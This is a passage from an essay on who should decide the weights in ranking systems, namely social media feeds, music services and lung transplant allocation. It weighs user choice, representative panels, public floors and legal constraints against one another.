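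Even a complete victory in court would not make the platforms' weights legitimate. The First Amendment limits what the government can do to a speaker. It protects editorial choices "whether fair or unfair," in the words of an older newspaper case that Kagan quotes, so a court can uphold a company's right to choose its weights without finding that anyone has reason to accept them. The right also applies only in the United States. A Dutch court ordered Meta to change how it offers its feeds, but before that ruling Dutch and American users had the same grounds for complaint.

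A company that tells judges its feed expresses its own editorial judgment can't credibly tell critics that the algorithm just gives people what they want.

### Leaving, knowing and answering

R Street offers some evidence for the second premise. It notes that policy changes at Twitter led many users to move to Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads, and that heavy moderation during the pandemic created a market for Truth Social and Rumble. But someone who leaves a social network also leaves the people on it, unless they all go together. Lazar considers such services inescapable because the benefits of using them are so great. In 1748, David Hume made fun of the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship asleep who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Quitting Facebook is much easier, but it may not be a real option for a shop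 whose customers are all there.

Leaving is also a poor way to tell a company what is wrong. When people posted less in 2017, Facebook's staff never established why. And leaving does nothing for people who were never users, such as someone falsely accused of a crime in a viral post.

The third premise is true within limits. Designers can run live experiments that outsiders can't, and they know which predictions are unreliable. This helps them forecast that a new weight will reduce comments by 3%, but not judge whether less hostility justifies that loss. Letting designers decide also doesn't necessarily put the experts in charge. At Facebook, researchers proposed changes and Zuckerberg set the limits.

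As for the fourth premise, owners can answer for their weights only if someone can question them and act on a bad answer. Facebook's users didn't know what to ask until the leaks. Courts can sometimes make owners answer after the harm, as the California jury did when it found YouTube and Meta negligent. However, the premise does identify a real weakness of panels, because nobody can dismiss a panel that has already disbanded. Public bodies do better. When the transplant network's board overruled its lung committee, the critics knew who had decided, by what margin and when the change would expire.

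So the argument works well for a custom feed on Bluesky, whose subscribers can switch to another in seconds. It gets weaker as leaving becomes harder and as more of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the owner.

### Who bears the cost

Listeners should decide the balance between familiar and new songs in their own music, because they are the ones bored or irritated when a music service gets it wrong. A slider with a sensible default seems enough. The best objection is that the balance also affects musicians. Suppose a service with 10 million listeners raises the share of new artists from 10 songs in 100 to 12. If each listener hears 100 songs a week, each gets two more unfamiliar ones, and new artists gain 20 million plays a week. Stray and colleagues say that even services designed purely for entertainment must consider how fairly they divide attention among artists. This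 is a good reason to give new artists some protection across the whole service, but a much weaker reason to override one listener who wants to hear the same album again.

Divisive posts may entertain the person scrolling while harming others, including the people under attack and perhaps everyone who has to live with angrier politics. Individual sliders can't resolve this conflict, and the company profits from the attention. It seems best for a representative panel to set limits that the company promises in advance to follow. In the United States, *Moody* would probably prevent a legislature from imposing limits meant to rebalance opinion, but it doesn't prevent a company from committing to a panel's limits voluntarily.

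The strongest objection to such limits is that campaigns for unpopular causes are usually divisive. A majority that reduces the reach of divisive posts may be protecting itself from criticism, even if the panel's procedure is fair. Limits on insults and threats are therefore easier to defend than limits on whatever makes people angry. Critics also need a way to show that a limit is silencing one side.

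It is also unclear who is harmed. R Street cites a study in which people who switched to chronological feeds became more likely to click on partisan news, and an experiment in which leaving social media before the 2020 election had no strong overall effect on polarization. The audit of Twitter suggests otherwise, but it measured only users' immediate reactions. If the wider effects turn out to be small, most of the harm falls on readers and the people under attack, which strengthens the case for letting readers choose, with a limit on abuse. People who interpret this evidence differently will therefore disagree about who should set the weights.

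Patients who need a scarce organ cannot each set their own weights, because a weight that helps one patient can lead to another's death, and neither can switch to a different system. All four standards therefore apply in full. The public should have a say in which results matter most, specialists should find a formula that produces those results, and a public body should publish its reasons, hear objections and correct mistakes.

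Some philosophers would reject the weights altogether. In 1977, John Taurek argued that if we can save either one person or five others, we should consider tossing a coin, because each of the six has as much to lose as the others. By similar reasoning, every suitable patient should have an equal chance of the lungs. The usual reply is that people would prefer a rule that saves more lives if they didn't know which patient they would be. That reply is less convincing when people do know. Patients with type O blood can tell in advance that a low weight on blood type will hurt them, so a rule that is better on average may still need to guarantee groups like theirs a minimum level of access.

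Taurek's argument is more appealing for near ties. In the example from the lung rules, Luis scores 1.19 points higher than Dana. At the current weights, that gap equals 92 days of predicted survival after transplant, so an error of a little over three months in either patient's forecast can reverse the order. When the difference is smaller than the likely error, a lottery might be fairer than the score.

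### Public floors with user choice above them

Most rankers affect both the user and other people, so it makes sense to divide the decision. A public body or a panel could set a floor, and each user could choose freely above it. The floor's effect depends on whether it applies to each user or to the average across users. For example, four listeners might want 2%, 8%, 15% and 40% of their songs to come from new artists.

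| Listener's choice | Floor of 10% for each listener | Average of 20%, everyone adds the same | Average of 20%, lowest raised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 5.75% | 12.5% |
| 8% | 10% | 11.75% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 15% | 18.75% | 15% |
| 40% | 40% | 43.75% | 40% |
| Average: 16.25% | 18.75% | 20% | 20% |

If the floor were an average of 10%, nobody would have to change anything, because the fourth listener's taste for new music would make up for the others. That suits the musicians, who care about total plays. A floor meant to protect each user, such as a minimum for safety warnings, has to hold for each of them. If an average floor is higher than the average of what people choose on their own, someone must also decide whose settings to override, as the last two columns show.

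American law allows the government to set some floors on what media companies carry. Federal rules required cable operators to give some channels to local broadcast stations, and the Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1997. Kagan distinguishes them from the Texas law by their purpose, which was to preserve local broadcasting for households without cable, not to change the mix of opinions. A floor for local news outlets might survive on similar grounds, though a court could easily suspect that the legislature just wanted more local news in people's feeds.

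California's law uses a default instead of a floor. It turns off personalization for minors and limits their feeds to an hour a day unless a parent agrees otherwise. The Ninth Circuit observed that families who don't share the state's view of the risks can opt out. An elected legislature made the rule, and the companies can contest it in court. But the parent makes the choice, so the 16-year-old who uses the feed has no formal say. Public defaults also have to be well designed. The same court blocked a default that hid like counts from minors, because the state had less restrictive ways to protect their mental health, but it let stand a default that makes their accounts private.

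The main risk with floors is that they add up. If five groups each win a floor of 20% of the feed, the user has nothing left to choose unless some posts count toward more than one floor. Whoever sets the floors should also limit the total share of the feed they can take up.

### Choosing how to choose

In all these arrangements, someone has already decided who takes part, what they decide and how to count their answers. The researchers at 412 Food Rescue chose the factors, and Meta chooses the subjects of its forums. If those choices need a legitimate method too, someone must choose that method, and so on without end. Someone must also choose what to measure, because a panel that sees figures for comments but none for loneliness can't weigh one against the other. Membership raises the same problem, since people can't vote on who may vote without first settling who may take part in that vote.

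One answer is that weights are legitimate if they can be traced to an institution whose authority people already accept. The lung weights come from a network that works under a federal regulation, which rests on a law passed by an elected Congress. The chain is long, and voters never considered whether efficiency should count for 15%, but most Americans recognize the authority of Congress. Platforms with users in dozens of countries have no comparable institution to rely on.

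Lazar ends the regress with a moral claim instead of another procedure. If people are equals who should shape the terms of their common life, the authority to govern them must come from them, through democratic procedures. He applies this to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions. He finds the board's decisions often reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but thinks it lacks authority because Facebook created it unilaterally.

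That seems too strict about origins. Congress had asked the delegates who wrote the US Constitution only to revise an earlier agreement, and most adults had no vote on whether to ratify the result. If a flawed beginning ruled out authority forever, hardly any government would have it. A defender of Lazar could answer that later citizens gained the power to amend the Constitution, while Facebook's users can't amend the board's charter. But that answer implies that the power to revise matters more than who made the first choice.

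The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson called a voting rule self-stable if its users would not vote under that rule to replace it. Suppose 60 of 100 people think that changing the weights should require a two-thirds majority, and the other 40 prefer a simple majority. Under simple majority rule, the 60 can switch to two-thirds, but the 40 can't then switch back, so the two-thirds rule is self-stable. However, a rule requiring unanimity would survive as long as one person wanted to keep it, so stability doesn't show that a rule is fair.

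Someone has to make the first choices, so the most practical answer is to keep those choices open to revision. Those affected must be able to change the weights, which objectives count, how to measure them and who takes part. The first designers still keep some influence, because later reviewers depend on the data the designers chose to collect. Detailed records reduce that influence. The transplant network had kept enough of them for researchers to work out the weights implicit in its old rules, and the committee could then reconsider those weights.
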